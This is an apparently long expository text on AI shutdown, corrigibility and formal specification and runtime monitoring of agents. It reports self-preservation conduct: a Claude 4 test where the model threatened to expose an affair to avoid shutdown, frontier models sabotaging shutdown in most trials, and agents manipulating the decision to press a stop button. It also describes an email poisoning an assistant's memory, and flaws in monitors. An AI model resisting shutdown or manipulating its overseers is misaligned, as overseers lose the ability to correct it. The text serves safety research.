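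Even a supervisor who knows what to do may not do it. Perez describes a February 2026 accident at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in which a man fell and became trapped at the bottom of an escalator. People passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later.

### Influence on the decision to press

An assistant can leave the button alone and still influence whether the supervisor wants to press it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) recounts a test in which Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor canceled the shutdown. The supervisor still had a strategy for turning the model off, so the alternating-time formula could have been true throughout.

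Soares and colleagues showed why an agent that maximizes a numerical score may try to influence the decision. Suppose the score is the value of its work if nobody presses the button, and a fixed number c if somebody does and it shuts down. In this example it has three options:

| Action | Value of work if nobody presses | Chance of a press | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the work | 10 | 50% | 5 + 0.5c |
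| Talk the supervisor out of pressing | 9 | 10% | 8.1 + 0.1c |
| Provoke the supervisor into pressing | 9 | 90% | 0.9 + 0.9c |

If c is below 7.75, talking the supervisor out of a press scores higher than doing the work. If c is above 10.25, provoking a press scores higher. The safe range between these values shrinks as the score penalty for manipulation falls. With no penalty, c would have to be exactly 10.

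Soares and colleagues examined Stuart Armstrong's method of adjusting the shutdown score so that the agent always expects the same score whether or not somebody presses the button. Such an agent shuts down when told to and won't accept any loss in its work to change the chance of a press. But it also won't accept any loss to make sure that its subagents can be shut down.

The system may even arrange for the button to be pressed. Suppose its work scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, for an average of 5. If it builds a device that presses the button on tails, the coin must have landed heads whenever the button isn't pressed, so the expected score without a press rises to 10. The adjustment then raises the shutdown score to 10 to match. Soares and colleagues concluded that no known method satisfied all their conditions: obeying the button, neither preventing nor causing a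 press, creating only subagents that also obey, and otherwise doing the work.

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, extends these results to agents that need not maximize a numerical score. In the first theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. The theorem assumes that the agent

- plans at least one step ahead,
- ranks two options the same way whatever else is available,
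- has transitive preferences, so that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C,
- prefers higher chances of better outcomes,
- doesn't mind shifts of probability between outcomes it ranks equally, and
- doesn't care in itself whether it has tried to manipulate the button.

Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers to stay on, and to cause a press if it prefers to shut down. The theorem concerns only the chance of a press, so it applies to persuasion as well as sabotage.

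The second theorem suggests that a useful agent will usually have such a preference. Suppose an agent discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts when the runs are the same length. If it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with two, it must prefer a short run with four facts to that long run. It can therefore lack a preference in at most six of the 36 possible pairings of a short run with a long one. This assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. The third theorem shows that agents willing to give something up now for more later will in some cases also give something up now to influence whether the button is pressed later. More patient agents will give up more.

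### Which influence to forbid

The firm might try to forbid the assistant from influencing the decision to press at all. This would resemble noninterference, since the supervisor's decision would be the same whatever the assistant did. But the supervisor needs to be able to react to what the assistant does. Soares and colleagues also note that some ways of making a press less likely are harmless. For instance, an agent that takes extra care to make its subagents obey shutdown commands may reassure its programmers, who then have less reason to press.

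Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, distinguish acceptable from unacceptable influence by considering whether the human still asks for shutdown when it is needed. Their standard, shutdown instructability, has three conditions:

- Obedience: if the human requested shutdown, the system and its subagents would shut down with probability 1.
- Vigilance: the human requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, they would expect a worse result from letting the system continue.
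- Caution: shutting the system down would leave the human no worse off, on average, than a neutral baseline.

Obedience applies even if the human never asks the assistant to shut down, because it concerns what would happen if they did. Caution rules out an assistant that makes itself indispensable. For example, if the assistant became the only one with the firm's payroll passwords, the supervisor could stop it but would have good reason not to.

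Carey and Everitt prove that a system satisfying all three conditions benefits the human on average, or at least does no harm. Whenever the human expects continuing to be worse than stopping, they ask the system to stop, and it does. Otherwise continuing is at least as good as stopping. The system therefore does at least as well as one that always stops, and the caution condition ensures that always stopping does no harm on average.

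Some manipulation remains possible. In Carey and Everitt's example, a system cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. Vigilance doesn't require anyone to stop the system, because its overall effect is good.

They also write that a cautious system that ensures vigilance can't avoid shutdown by withholding information, but their definition allows some withholding. Suppose nine out of ten jobs are each worth 20 to the firm, the tenth costs it 100, and stopping a job is worth 0. If the assistant hides which job is harmful, the supervisor expects an average gain of 8 per job, so letting them all continue counts as vigilance. If the supervisor had known which job was harmful, they would have stopped it.

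LTL could express a version of vigilance as G(should_stop → press), but should_stop is as hard to define as a correct answer to an open-ended question. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that designers who had a full description of the human's values could simply build a system that pursues those values. They suggest approximations, such as training an agent to explain the consequences of its plans and to prefer actions that people can reverse.

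### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad doubts these arguments show that an agent about to cause an existential catastrophe would be hard to shut down. Staying on helps with many goals, but an agent may also have goals that conflict with it, such as respecting people's wishes. A catastrophe would itself defeat many goals.

Thorstad's objection to Thornley's first theorem concerns what happens once a human asks the agent to shut down. A dog may prefer to eat something it finds on a walk and still drop it when told to. A request also carries information, since people who urgently ask an agent to stop may have noticed a danger. An agent that cares about human preferences may then prefer to shut down, or object to manipulating the button. Thorstad argues that ruling this out would require showing that the agent would be badly mistaken about human preferences or largely indifferent to them.

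This objection is strongest once a shutdown request has been made. It is weaker against the worry that an assistant might act earlier to make a request less likely. It also depends on what the assistant values, whereas a switch that the assistant can't affect gives the supervisor control whatever those values are.

Thorstad also criticizes a solution by Thornley and colleagues, which gives up complete preferences and trains agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths. In one simple game, an agent can extend its run from two steps to five and use the extra steps to collect more coins. The trained agent extends the run only half the time, however many coins it would gain. Thorstad calls this loss a safety tax and argues that judging whether it is worth accepting requires better evidence about shutdown resistance.

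### Tests on language models

The main evidence so far comes from Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. They ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. The models worked through a list of math problems and learned partway that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. By Thorstad's account, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time when they had no instruction to allow shutdown. Instructions in the user's message reduced these rates:

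| Instruction | o3 | GPT-5 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with shutdown | 2% | 0% | 72% |
| Comply even if it interferes with the task | – | – | 67% |
| Put shutdown above every other instruction | – | – | 2% |

Schlatter and colleagues found that models were less likely to obey an explicit instruction not to interfere with shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put standing rules, than when it was in the user's message. Some models resisted shutdown in up to 97% of trials despite being given such an instruction.

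Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued that the models resisted shutdown because of ambiguous instructions, which required them both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. Thorstad reports that the team eliminated the resistance in three models by giving clearer instructions, even when it told the models that a more capable system would replace them.

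These results are evidence against a strong general drive for self-preservation in those models. They also show that some models put an unfinished task ahead of a shutdown unless their instructions settle the conflict. This is another reason for the firm to end the duty to answer when the stop signal arrives. A model may not follow even a clear formula, as Grok 4's 67% shows.

Thorstad adds that this was only one kind of task, and that resistance in it caused no significant harm. The models in the table are also old now. *ShutdownMod* (2026) tests seven newer ones, including GPT-5.6-Sol, Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.6. It builds shutdown tests from ordinary coding benchmarks and records of real developers' sessions, partly because models may recognize familiar tests and behave differently.

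### Interruptibility in guidance and law

Guidance on AI agents often uses "interruptibility" to mean more than an off switch. Operators should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent should be unable to tamper with the controls. The ability to stop the agent at any point corresponds to AG ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off, preferably with a deadline added. The ban on tampering corresponds to a condition on the switch.

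Reversal is a much stronger requirement. An operator can't undo a message once a supplier has read it, so an assistant whose actions must always be reversible couldn't send one. The firm could require approval for irreversible actions instead. This definition of interruptibility also doesn't limit how an agent may influence an operator's decision to use the controls.

The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts the system in a safe state. Perez objects that such rules rarely specify who may stop the system, when they may do so or what counts as a safe state. A formula leaves the same questions open until someone defines "supervisor", "press" and "off".

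Perez also had two language models classify reported incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, incidents involving agents mostly lacked the technical means to carry it out, while those involving informational, economic and societal harms mostly lacked the legal or institutional authority.

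## What an input-output contract leaves out

An AI system that only answered questions would seem to have little need of a stop button. One could specify it with an input-output contract, which consists of a precondition on the question and a postcondition on the answer. The argument that such a tool is safe has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The tool does nothing except turn queries into answers.
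2. The contract covers every answer, and every answer meets it.
3. Therefore the contract covers everything the tool does that matters.

The conclusion establishes the tool's safety only if the postcondition also excludes every harmful answer. Such a postcondition would be hard to write, since nobody can write a checkable one even for a fair summary. Even with a perfect postcondition, the argument would depend on the tool doing nothing except answer.

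### The case for tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, defended a version of this premise in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on risks from advanced AI. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012) uses Google Maps as its example of a tool. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the user can follow or ignore, and the user can also change the settings. In Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both begin by calculating which action A would maximize some parameter P, given a data set D. An agent then executes A, while a tool shows the user A, its probable results and other high-scoring actions.

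Karnofsky saw no reason to expect a tool to deceive, because it is instructed to calculate and report, not to maximize anything. It might still misunderstand a question and rank the wrong action first. Karnofsky also thought that nearly all existing software could run as a tool, and that programmers can leave out the execution wherever they can separate it from the calculation. He concluded that tool AI would be "far more safe" than an agent, which is a weaker claim than the argument above needs.

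Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that "show the user a plan" sounds harmless only when stated in English. He pointed out that the program has to choose one explanation out of many. A formal rule for choosing might be to model the user, predict how well the user's beliefs would match reality after each explanation, and select on that basis. Such a program chooses its output by its effect on a person, so the reporting step itself involves maximizing something.

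Users can't always check the explanation either. If someone asks the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommends a move, the full answer is a search tree with billions of branches. A tool might also propose a protein that cures cancer when no human can verify how it will fold. Having people carry out a plan provides little protection against a bad one if they don't understand it.

Yudkowsky also doubted that software naturally takes the form of a tool. Computers reallocate memory without user approval, cars adjust their own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People mostly notice the software that requests their input. He left open whether a question-answering design might be best, but thought it would need the same kind of expert analysis as an agent.

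The premise is plainly false for the agents that Barke and Murali describe, which call tools, remember facts and delegate work. It is much closer to true for a single call to a language model.

### Six omissions

A contract for answering doesn't restrict what the tool does before it answers. Suppose a user asks the firm's assistant for the March total, and the assistant uploads the invoices to a public website, adds them up there and returns the correct answer, 450. Harder questions may require more elaborate steps. Yudkowsky notes that finding a method that solves any Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves took thirty years of research and a computer cluster. A tool that improved on human solutions to such problems would need to do original research and write its own code. Barke and Murali suggest specifications that forbid every action they don't explicitly allow, G(act → allowed), because a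 list of forbidden actions is likely to omit some that should be on it.

Memory lets one call affect the next. Suppose the assistant's contract requires it to name a supplier that can deliver by Friday, and several can. One of them sends an email telling the assistant to prefer its products, and the assistant saves this instruction in its notes. From then on it always names that supplier, though every answer still meets the contract. Barke and Murali point out that an agent may revise its memory, instructions and code while it runs, so the program someone checked last week may differ from the one running today.

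Some calls are acceptable only in a certain order. Two of Barke and Murali's examples are that an agent must authenticate a customer before it retrieves the customer's order, and that it must not use a confirmation code twice. If the retrieval tool's contract only relates order numbers to orders, an agent that skips the authentication still satisfies it. For one customer and one code c, the two rules in LTL are

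¬retrieve W authenticate and G(use(c) → X G ¬use(c)).

A contract would need history variables to express these rules.

A system may also act when nobody has asked it anything. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, the post that contained Karnofsky's critique, a system administrator described writing programs that answered a question and, once they did so reliably, letting them act with as little human input as possible. These programs often ended up as daemons, which run in the background without anyone calling them. The firm's assistant might change in the same way, at first reporting the price of paper on request and later checking it every night and placing orders. No query prompts the nightly orders, so the contract for answering queries doesn't apply to them.

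Two tools can give the same answer at very different costs. One might find the cheapest supplier with three searches and another with fifty thousand. A postcondition on the total applies only after the money is spent. The limit has to hold at every step, G(spent ≤ budget), like the travel agency's budget, so that the controlling program can refuse the first search that would exceed it.

An answer can also change the world after the tool returns it. Suppose depositors ask a widely trusted tool whether their bank will fail this month. If it answers yes, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. If it answers no, they leave their money in and the bank survives. Either answer would turn out correct, so a contract that requires correct predictions permits both, and the tool's choice determines whether the bank fails. Another comment on Karnofsky's post argued that an AI built to make accurate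 predictions would tend to make self-fulfilling ones if it could model their effects.

Yudkowsky repeats a commenter's example in which a patient asks a tool for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool answers that the patient will certainly die soon, and the patient commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* adds that a tool's answers might manipulate users into asking easy questions, and that changing the world can make questions about it easier to answer.

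A tool's answer can have effects after the call has ended, and a postcondition on the answer can refer to them only as predictions. The temporal formula G ¬harm ("harm never occurs") covers later steps, but it is also violated by harm that the answer didn't cause. Distinguishing harm the answer caused from other harm requires, as with noninterference, comparison with a second run in which the tool gives a different answer.

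### Programs that run side by side

A contract also omits the states a program passes through, which matters when another program can see or change them. Suppose x is the number of reams of paper on the firm's shared order form. Two versions of a tool add two reams:

x := x + 2

x := x + 1; x := x + 1

Each version, running alone, raises x by 2 from any starting value. They therefore have the same input-output relation and satisfy the same Hoare triples. Now suppose that x starts at 0 and that the supervisor clears the form, x := 0, at about the same time. If each assignment is a single step, the final value of x depends on the order of the steps:

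| When x := 0 runs | Final x with x := x + 2 | Final x with x := x + 1 twice |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tool starts | 2 | 2 |
| Between the tool's two steps | – | 1 |
| After the tool finishes | 0 | 0 |

If the supplier sells paper only in pairs of reams, the version with two steps can produce an order that the supplier will reject.

So no rule can calculate the input-output relation of two programs running together from their separate input-output relations. Both versions of the tool have the same input-output relation, so any such rule would give the same result for both, but the correct results differ.

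The same thing happens to Hoare triples. Apt and Olderog start with x = 0 and run two programs in parallel. One executes x := x + 1 twice, and the other executes x := 2. Each program alone ends with x = 2, but together they can end with x = 3 if x := 2 runs between the two additions.

In *Verification of Concurrent Programs*, Manna and Pnueli (1981) argued that any method for concurrent programs must deal with sequences of execution steps and describe events in the middle of a run. They gave this as a reason for using temporal logic. The lecture notes *Operational methods in semantics* (2025) argue that two programs with the same meaning should be interchangeable inside any larger program, but that programs with the same input-output relation aren't interchangeable once something else runs in parallel.

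How much more does one need to know about each program? Svyatlovskiy, Mermelstein and Lahav (2024), in *Compositional Semantics for Shared-Variable Concurrency (Extended Version)*, describe an answer that Stephen Brookes gave in 1996. Brookes represented a program by sequences of pairs of states. Each pair records the state before and after some of the program's own steps, and between pairs the surroundings may change the state in any way. The version of the tool with two additions has the sequence

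⟨0, 1⟩, ⟨0, 1⟩.

The tool raises x from 0 to 1, something else resets x to 0, and the tool raises it to 1 again. The version x := x + 2 cannot produce this sequence, so this description distinguishes the two versions.

However, Brookes's description can be too detailed. Svyatlovskiy and colleagues found that it distinguishes some programs that behave identically alongside any program that uses only realistic instructions. Only a program that can check and change the entire memory in one step would reveal the difference. The researchers proposed recording only what a program writes and what it expects its surroundings to write, then treating certain patterns of writes as equivalent.

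### The Brock–Ackerman anomaly

Giving each component private memory doesn't remove the problem if the components still exchange messages. Brock (1983), in *A Formal Model of Non-determinate Dataflow Computation*, demonstrates this with an example he and William Ackerman published two years earlier.

The example has two components, S₁ and S₂, each with two input channels and one output channel. Each component makes two copies of the first value on each input channel, merges all the copies into one stream in an arbitrary order, and outputs the first two values of that stream. The only difference is that S₁ outputs each value as soon as it is available, while S₂ waits until it has both.

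This difference doesn't appear in the relation between input and output sequences. If x arrives on one channel and nothing on the other, both components output x x. If x arrives on one channel and y on the other, either component can output x x, x y, y x or y y.

Brock then connects the output back to the second input through a component that multiplies by 5, and sends the number 1 to the first input. With S₁ in the loop:

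1. S₁ copies the 1 and outputs the first copy.
2. That output returns to the second input as a 5.
3. S₁ can now output either the second 1 or the 5.

The possible outputs are therefore 1 1 and 1 5. With S₂ in the loop, nothing can return to the second input until S₂ has chosen both of its outputs. By then it has received only the two copies of 1, so it can only output 1 1.

Two versions of an assistant that proposes two delivery dates to a supplier could differ in when they choose the second date. If the assistant sends the first proposal before choosing the second, the supplier's reaction can influence the second. If it chooses both before sending either, the supplier can't influence them. A contract that lists the permitted pairs of proposals doesn't distinguish between the two versions.

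Robert Keller had earlier shown that a simple rule for connecting components gives impossible results. In a slightly modified version of his example, one component merges an incoming 5 with a 6 that a second component computes from the first one's output. The simple rule allows the output 6 5, although the 6 can't exist until the 5 has come out. Brock observed that this example excludes only the simple rule and that a cleverer one might have worked, but S₁ and S₂ show that no rule can work if it uses input-output relations alone.

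Brock fixed this by adding to each input-output pair a record of which values had to exist before which others. He called the result a scenario. When S₂ outputs x y, both inputs must come before the first output. In the loop, the second input comes after the first output, so this scenario would require the first output to come before itself, which is impossible. S₁ has a scenario in which the first output depends only on the first input, and this scenario is possible in the loop.

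Gilles Kahn had already shown that input-output functions are enough to describe networks of this kind if each component's inputs fully determine its outputs. Language models that sample their words at random don't meet this condition.

### When a contract may be enough

A defender of the tool argument can accept all this and restrict the claim to a tool that

- is stateless, keeping nothing from one call to the next,
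- is isolated, sharing no data or channels with anything else while it runs,
- is bounded in time, and
- runs only when someone calls it.

Most of the earlier examples don't apply to such a tool. It can't upload the invoices, save the supplier's advice or place orders at night, and nothing else can interfere with it during a call. The contract still leaves out the answer's effects on the world and any resources the tool uses other than time.

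Isolation has strong mathematical support. Apt and Olderog recount that Hoare called parallel components disjoint if no variable that one of them can change appears in another. If the pre- and postconditions respect the same division, proofs about disjoint components combine easily. From {P₁} S₁ {Q₁} and {P₂} S₂ {Q₂} one may infer

{P₁ ∧ P₂} S₁ ∥ S₂ {Q₁ ∧ Q₂},

where ∥ means "runs in parallel with". *Scenes* (2026) proves a similar theorem: if every run of P ends with F true, and Q doesn't interfere with F, then F is also true at the end whenever P runs beside Q.

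But the conditions on the tool are largely conditions on the system around it, and they apply over time. Let m₀ be the tool's original memory, and let "running" be true from each call until it returns:

| Condition | Requirement on the surrounding system |
|---|---|
| Stateless | G(call → memory = m₀) |
| Isolated | G(running → ¬shared_access) |
| Bounded in time | G(call → F≤k return) |
| Runs only when called | (¬running W call) ∧ G(return → X(¬running W call)) |

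The requirement on memory could also be a precondition of every call. The rule that the tool run only when called can't be part of a contract for calls, because it concerns the time between calls. All four requirements are safety properties, and the controlling program can enforce them by wiping the memory, closing off shared data, cutting off slow calls and starting the tool only on request. A plain contract is therefore enough for the tool only if a temporal specification holds for the system that runs it.

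One call to a language model can meet all four conditions, but the firm's assistant doesn't, because the controlling program copies earlier outputs into later inputs. Wiping the model's memory between calls doesn't remove notes that the program includes in the next query.

Karnofsky's tool comes close to the defender's conditions. It treats its data set as fixed, though it can recommend how to collect more data if needed. Even self-improvement would stop after a set number of rounds and yield a new tool. But he allowed the tool a few simple actions chosen in advance as safe, such as using Google's programming interface, and suggested dropping some human reviews once experience showed they weren't needed. A query to an outside service breaks isolation because the service receives the query. If nobody reviews the tool's proposals for collecting data, it acts on its own plans. Karnofsky wanted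 testing to come before such steps, and the system administrator's account suggests that people will take them whenever a tool has proved reliable.

### Frame conditions

Instead of restricting the tool until a plain contract is enough, one can put more into the contract. A frame condition lists the variables that a component may change and requires all the others to keep their initial values. If the assistant may change only its reply, the condition is

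v = v₀ for every variable v except reply.

The version of the addition triple that protected x and y contained a small frame condition. The firm could use one to forbid the assistant from deleting an invoice while adding up the total. In an ordinary postcondition, though, a frame condition compares only the initial and final states, so the assistant could delete the invoice and restore it before returning without violating the condition. Another program might look for the file while it is missing.

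### Rely-guarantee

Cliff Jones introduced rely-guarantee reasoning in the early 1980s to extend contracts to programs that share variables. Each component has a precondition, a postcondition and two conditions on single steps. The rely condition describes the changes other programs may make, and the guarantee condition describes the changes the component itself may make. To meet its contract, a component must satisfy the guarantee condition at each of its own steps, and the postcondition if it finishes, whenever the precondition holds at the start and every outside step satisfies the rely condition.

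For the order form, write x for the value before a step and x′ for the value after it. Both programs start with x = 0:

| Program | Rely | Guarantee | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|---|
| x := x + 2 | x′ = x or x′ = 0 | x′ = x or x′ = x + 2 | x = 0 or x = 2 |
| x := 0 | x′ = x or x′ = x + 2 | x′ = x or x′ = 0 | x is even |

Each program's guarantee implies the other's rely condition, so the two can run together and both postconditions hold at the end. The version that adds 1 twice can't replace x := x + 2, because its first step changes x from 0 to 1, which the guarantee forbids.

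A guarantee can also contain a frame condition that applies at every step. An assistant that deleted the invoice would violate this condition at that step, even if it restored the invoice later.

The conditions still have to hold despite interference. In this example the tool's postcondition can't be x = 2, because the rely condition allows the supervisor to clear the form after the tool has finished adding.

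### Assume-guarantee contracts

Rely and guarantee conditions limit single steps. An assume-guarantee contract can use any properties of traces, including LTL formulas. It consists of an assumption A about the surroundings and a guarantee B, and a component M meets it if

Traces(M) ⊆ ¬A ∪ B.

Every trace of M must either violate the assumption or satisfy the guarantee. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* describes an agent that issues refunds. The contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorization information and guarantees that the agent refunds no more than the authorized amount. The customer's refund request is a trigger inside the guarantee, not part of the assumption, and it creates a duty during the run. The agent is at fault if it pays too much while the service works properly, but a service failure is the environment's fault.

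This definition can excuse a component too easily. Let "invalid" mean that the service supplies invalid information, and "overpay" that the agent exceeds the limit. The contract is

G ¬invalid → G ¬overpay.

Suppose the agent overpays at step 3 and the service first supplies invalid information at step 10. The assumption is false on this trace, so the trace satisfies the contract, although the failure at step 10 can't have caused the overpayment at step 3. A better requirement is

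¬overpay W invalid,

which forbids the agent to overpay before the service has failed. The same issue affects checks on agents. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision* proves that for a safety guarantee, checking a run as it happens and checking the complete log give the same verdict, provided that the assumption holds throughout the log. On the refund trace they would disagree. A live check would find a violation at step 3, while a check of the complete log would report only that the assumption had failed.

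Two components may each rely on the other's guarantee. Suppose the firm's assistant must not send a malformed message unless the supplier's agent has sent one earlier, and vice versa. Then neither ever sends one, because sending the first would break the rule. Cau and Collette (1996), in *Parallel composition of assumption-commitment specifications*, unified the rules for combining such specifications when programs share variables and when they exchange messages.

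Circular reasoning of this kind can fail for liveness. Suppose the assistant promises to eventually confirm an order if the supplier's agent eventually confirms it, and the supplier's agent makes the matching promise. Both can meet their contracts by never confirming anything.

### Reactive contracts

A reactive contract keeps the precondition and postcondition and adds a condition for intermediate states, called a pericondition. The pericondition applies while the component is unfinished and waiting for its environment. It can refer to the events so far and to the events the component is ready to accept.

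For the firm's assistant, the precondition might be that the user has permission to place orders, and the postcondition might be that the completed order matches the user's request. The pericondition might be that the assistant has sent no order without approval and is ready to accept the stop signal. If the assistant asks the user to approve an order and the user never replies, the postcondition never applies, but the pericondition applies throughout the wait. The assistant would violate its contract if it placed the order anyway or stopped accepting the signal.

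## Writing and checking these requirements for running agents

To hold its assistant to formulas like these, the firm has to choose a logic for each requirement, define the events the formulas refer to, and write the formulas correctly. It also needs a monitor, a program that checks the formulas against a run that is still in progress and reports or blocks violations.

### Which logic for which requirement

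Barke and Murali list 21 example requirements for agents and suggest a logic for each. They found ten of the 21 in existing work on agent reliability. They describe seven more as natural extensions of that work, and the other four are at least partly speculation. Eight of the 21 give an idea of the range:

| Requirement | Suggested logic | In existing work? |
|---|---|---|
| A tool's inputs and outputs satisfy its precondition and postcondition. | First-order logic | Yes |
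| An agent never uses a capability after someone revokes it. | LTL | Yes |
| A confirmation code matches the one requested, and the agent uses it once. | Session types | Yes |
| Spending on tool calls stays within the budget. | Trace logic with counting | Yes |
| The probability of reaching an unsafe state is at most ε. | PCTL | Yes |
| The output doesn't depend on a source marked as possible junk. | HyperLTL | Extension |
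| The agent produces a result within n seconds. | Timed logic | Extension |
| The agent drops a belief once evidence contradicts it. | Dynamic epistemic logic | Speculative |

First-order logic has variables and the quantifiers "for every" and "for some", but no temporal operators. Session types describe the order in which programs may exchange messages, and epistemic logics have operators for knowledge and belief.

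Barke and Murali suggest plain LTL for only three of the 21 requirements. These are the rule on revoked capabilities and the earlier rules on deleting a resource and retrieving a customer's order. All three are safety properties. Only one requirement on the list, that an agent release each resource it acquires, demands that something happen without setting a deadline.

They don't think expressive power should settle the choice. People can convey a requirement in English, or write a program to check it if they know how. A logic is useful for the algorithms that come with it, and logics differ in how well software can reason in them and how much computation it takes to decide whether a formula holds.

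Choosing a logic does not settle what the atomic propositions mean. A cooking agent's rules might mention rotten food, and a fallible model may have to decide whether the food is rotten. Barke and Murali would like the relations between such predicates to be explicit, such as "rotten" excluding "safe to eat", but they know of no well-developed formal method for recording them.

### Turning a run into a log

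Barke and Murali's rule about resources appears in two wordings. In their list, every acquisition must have a matching release later, before the next acquisition. In their discussion, nobody may acquire a resource twice without a release in between. For a single resource, the two versions are

G(acquire → X(¬acquire U release))

G(acquire → X(¬acquire W release)).

An agent that acquires a file lock and never releases it violates the first formula but satisfies the second, because only the first has a liveness part.

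The verdict can also depend on how software turns the run into events. In the earlier example of an agent that hands its work to a sub-agent, the log may record the first agent's release early or late:

| Log | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Event 4 | Both formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | acquire | release | acquire | release | True |
| B | acquire | acquire | release | release | False |

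Barke and Murali conclude that the procedure for producing logs needs its own careful definition. ContrAgent, the monitoring system in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, defines one such procedure. It gives each agent action one position in the log and adds a tool's result to the record of the call that produced it. Inputs from outside update the stored context but don't get a position.

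This choice would change a verdict on the firm's assistant. On the nine-step trace, G(stop → X halted) is false because the web search comes between the stop signal and the halt. A log built ContrAgent's way would first show the signal at the position of the web search. If halting counts as an action, the assistant halts at the next position, so the same formula is true. The firm would then have to write its rule differently, for example by forbidding any search at a position where the signal has already arrived.

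### How people get formulas wrong

Over two years, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues studied in four rounds how learners and researchers understand LTL. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) reports that people made the most errors when translating English into LTL, which is what someone writing a requirement has to do. Recurring mistakes included treating U as W and reading a formula as if it began with G when it didn't. A follow-up study in 2024 covered LTLf, the version for finite traces, and found mistakes even among experts.

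Errors of this kind also reach published specifications. One of ContrAgent's example rules requires the agent to reconfirm before it sends anything after reading untrusted content. The formula given for it is

(¬send U reconfirm) ∨ G ¬send,

which is the same as ¬send W reconfirm. It doesn't mention untrusted content. Suppose an agent reconfirms, then reads an untrusted web page, and then sends a message. The English rule forbids this, but the formula allows it. Conversely, an agent that sends a message without having read anything untrusted obeys the English rule and violates the formula. A formula closer to the English is

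G(read_untrusted → (¬send W reconfirm)).

### How models get formulas wrong

Few people can write these formulas reliably, so many researchers have language models do it. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing requirements for agents, and they consider translation into formulas the main bottleneck. In the studies they cite, leading models wrote grammatically valid LTL more than 90% of the time, but the formulas often didn't capture the intended meaning. No study reported a rate of such errors below 10% for open-ended subjects.

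The most precise figures on translation from English concern the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), in which each action has a precondition and a list of effects. A PDDL planning problem consists of a starting state and a goal, so it resembles a precondition and postcondition for the whole plan. On the Planetarium benchmark, GPT-4o turned English descriptions into valid PDDL problems 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of the translations were equivalent to the correct problem. The best model trained for the task reached 34.2%. The precondition-and-effect style evidently does not protect against mistranslation, though current models would probably do better.

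A wrong formula can be worse than none, because a checker may then report that an unsafe plan has no violations. In ContrAgent, a model fills in templates whose atomic propositions come from a fixed list. Software then translates each formula back into English for a person to review. It also looks for sets of rules that can't all hold together, but can miss conflicts. For example, the firm's earlier pair of rules, which forbade answers after the stop signal but required an answer to every request, would pass because a session without a stop signal can satisfy both.

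More recent models have done well on at least one policy. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to translate a retailer's customer-service policy into their specification language. The model added some unnecessary checks, but an agent using its rules and one using handwritten rules each completed 42.11% of tasks, and neither had any recorded violations. The test covered only this policy, which has precise rules, and one small agent model.

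### What a monitor can enforce by halting

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* showed that a monitor that can only watch a run and halt it can enforce only safety properties, meaning requirements whose every violation is settled after finitely many steps. The monitor must stop every run that would violate the requirement and leave alone every run that satisfies it. If it stopped a run that could still continue in a way that satisfied the requirement, it would also stop that acceptable run, because the two are identical up to that point. So it can stop a run only when no continuation would satisfy the requirement, and every violating run must reach such a point after finitely many steps.

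A halting monitor can't enforce every safety property, because it can't block some violating events, such as the passing of a deadline. For a liveness property such as G(request → F answer), the monitor never has a reason to halt the run, and doing so would guarantee that no answer comes.

Monitors for agents often block a single call instead of ending the run. In an example from Barke and Murali, an agent proposes a refund for an order whose return status is "not shipped". The monitor blocks the refund because the item must come back first, and the agent then asks for confirmation of the return. Blocking a call before it runs lets the agent recover from this kind of mistake. After an irreversible action, such as sending an email, the monitor can only abort the run, restart it or bring in a person.

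Barke and Murali describe the check on the returned item as a pending obligation. The obligation is conditional, because an agent that never issues a refund never has to make the check. The rule has the form ¬refund W verified and is a safety property.

### Inserting and delaying actions

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies monitors that can also suppress actions and insert new ones. Such a monitor can delay an action by suppressing it and inserting it later, which lets the monitor enforce some requirements that aren't safety properties.

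Suppose the firm requires a receipt after every payment, written G(pay → F receipt). A monitor can hold each payment until the assistant proposes the matching receipt and then release both. If the assistant never proposes a receipt, the monitor never releases the payment, and the formula holds because no payment was made.

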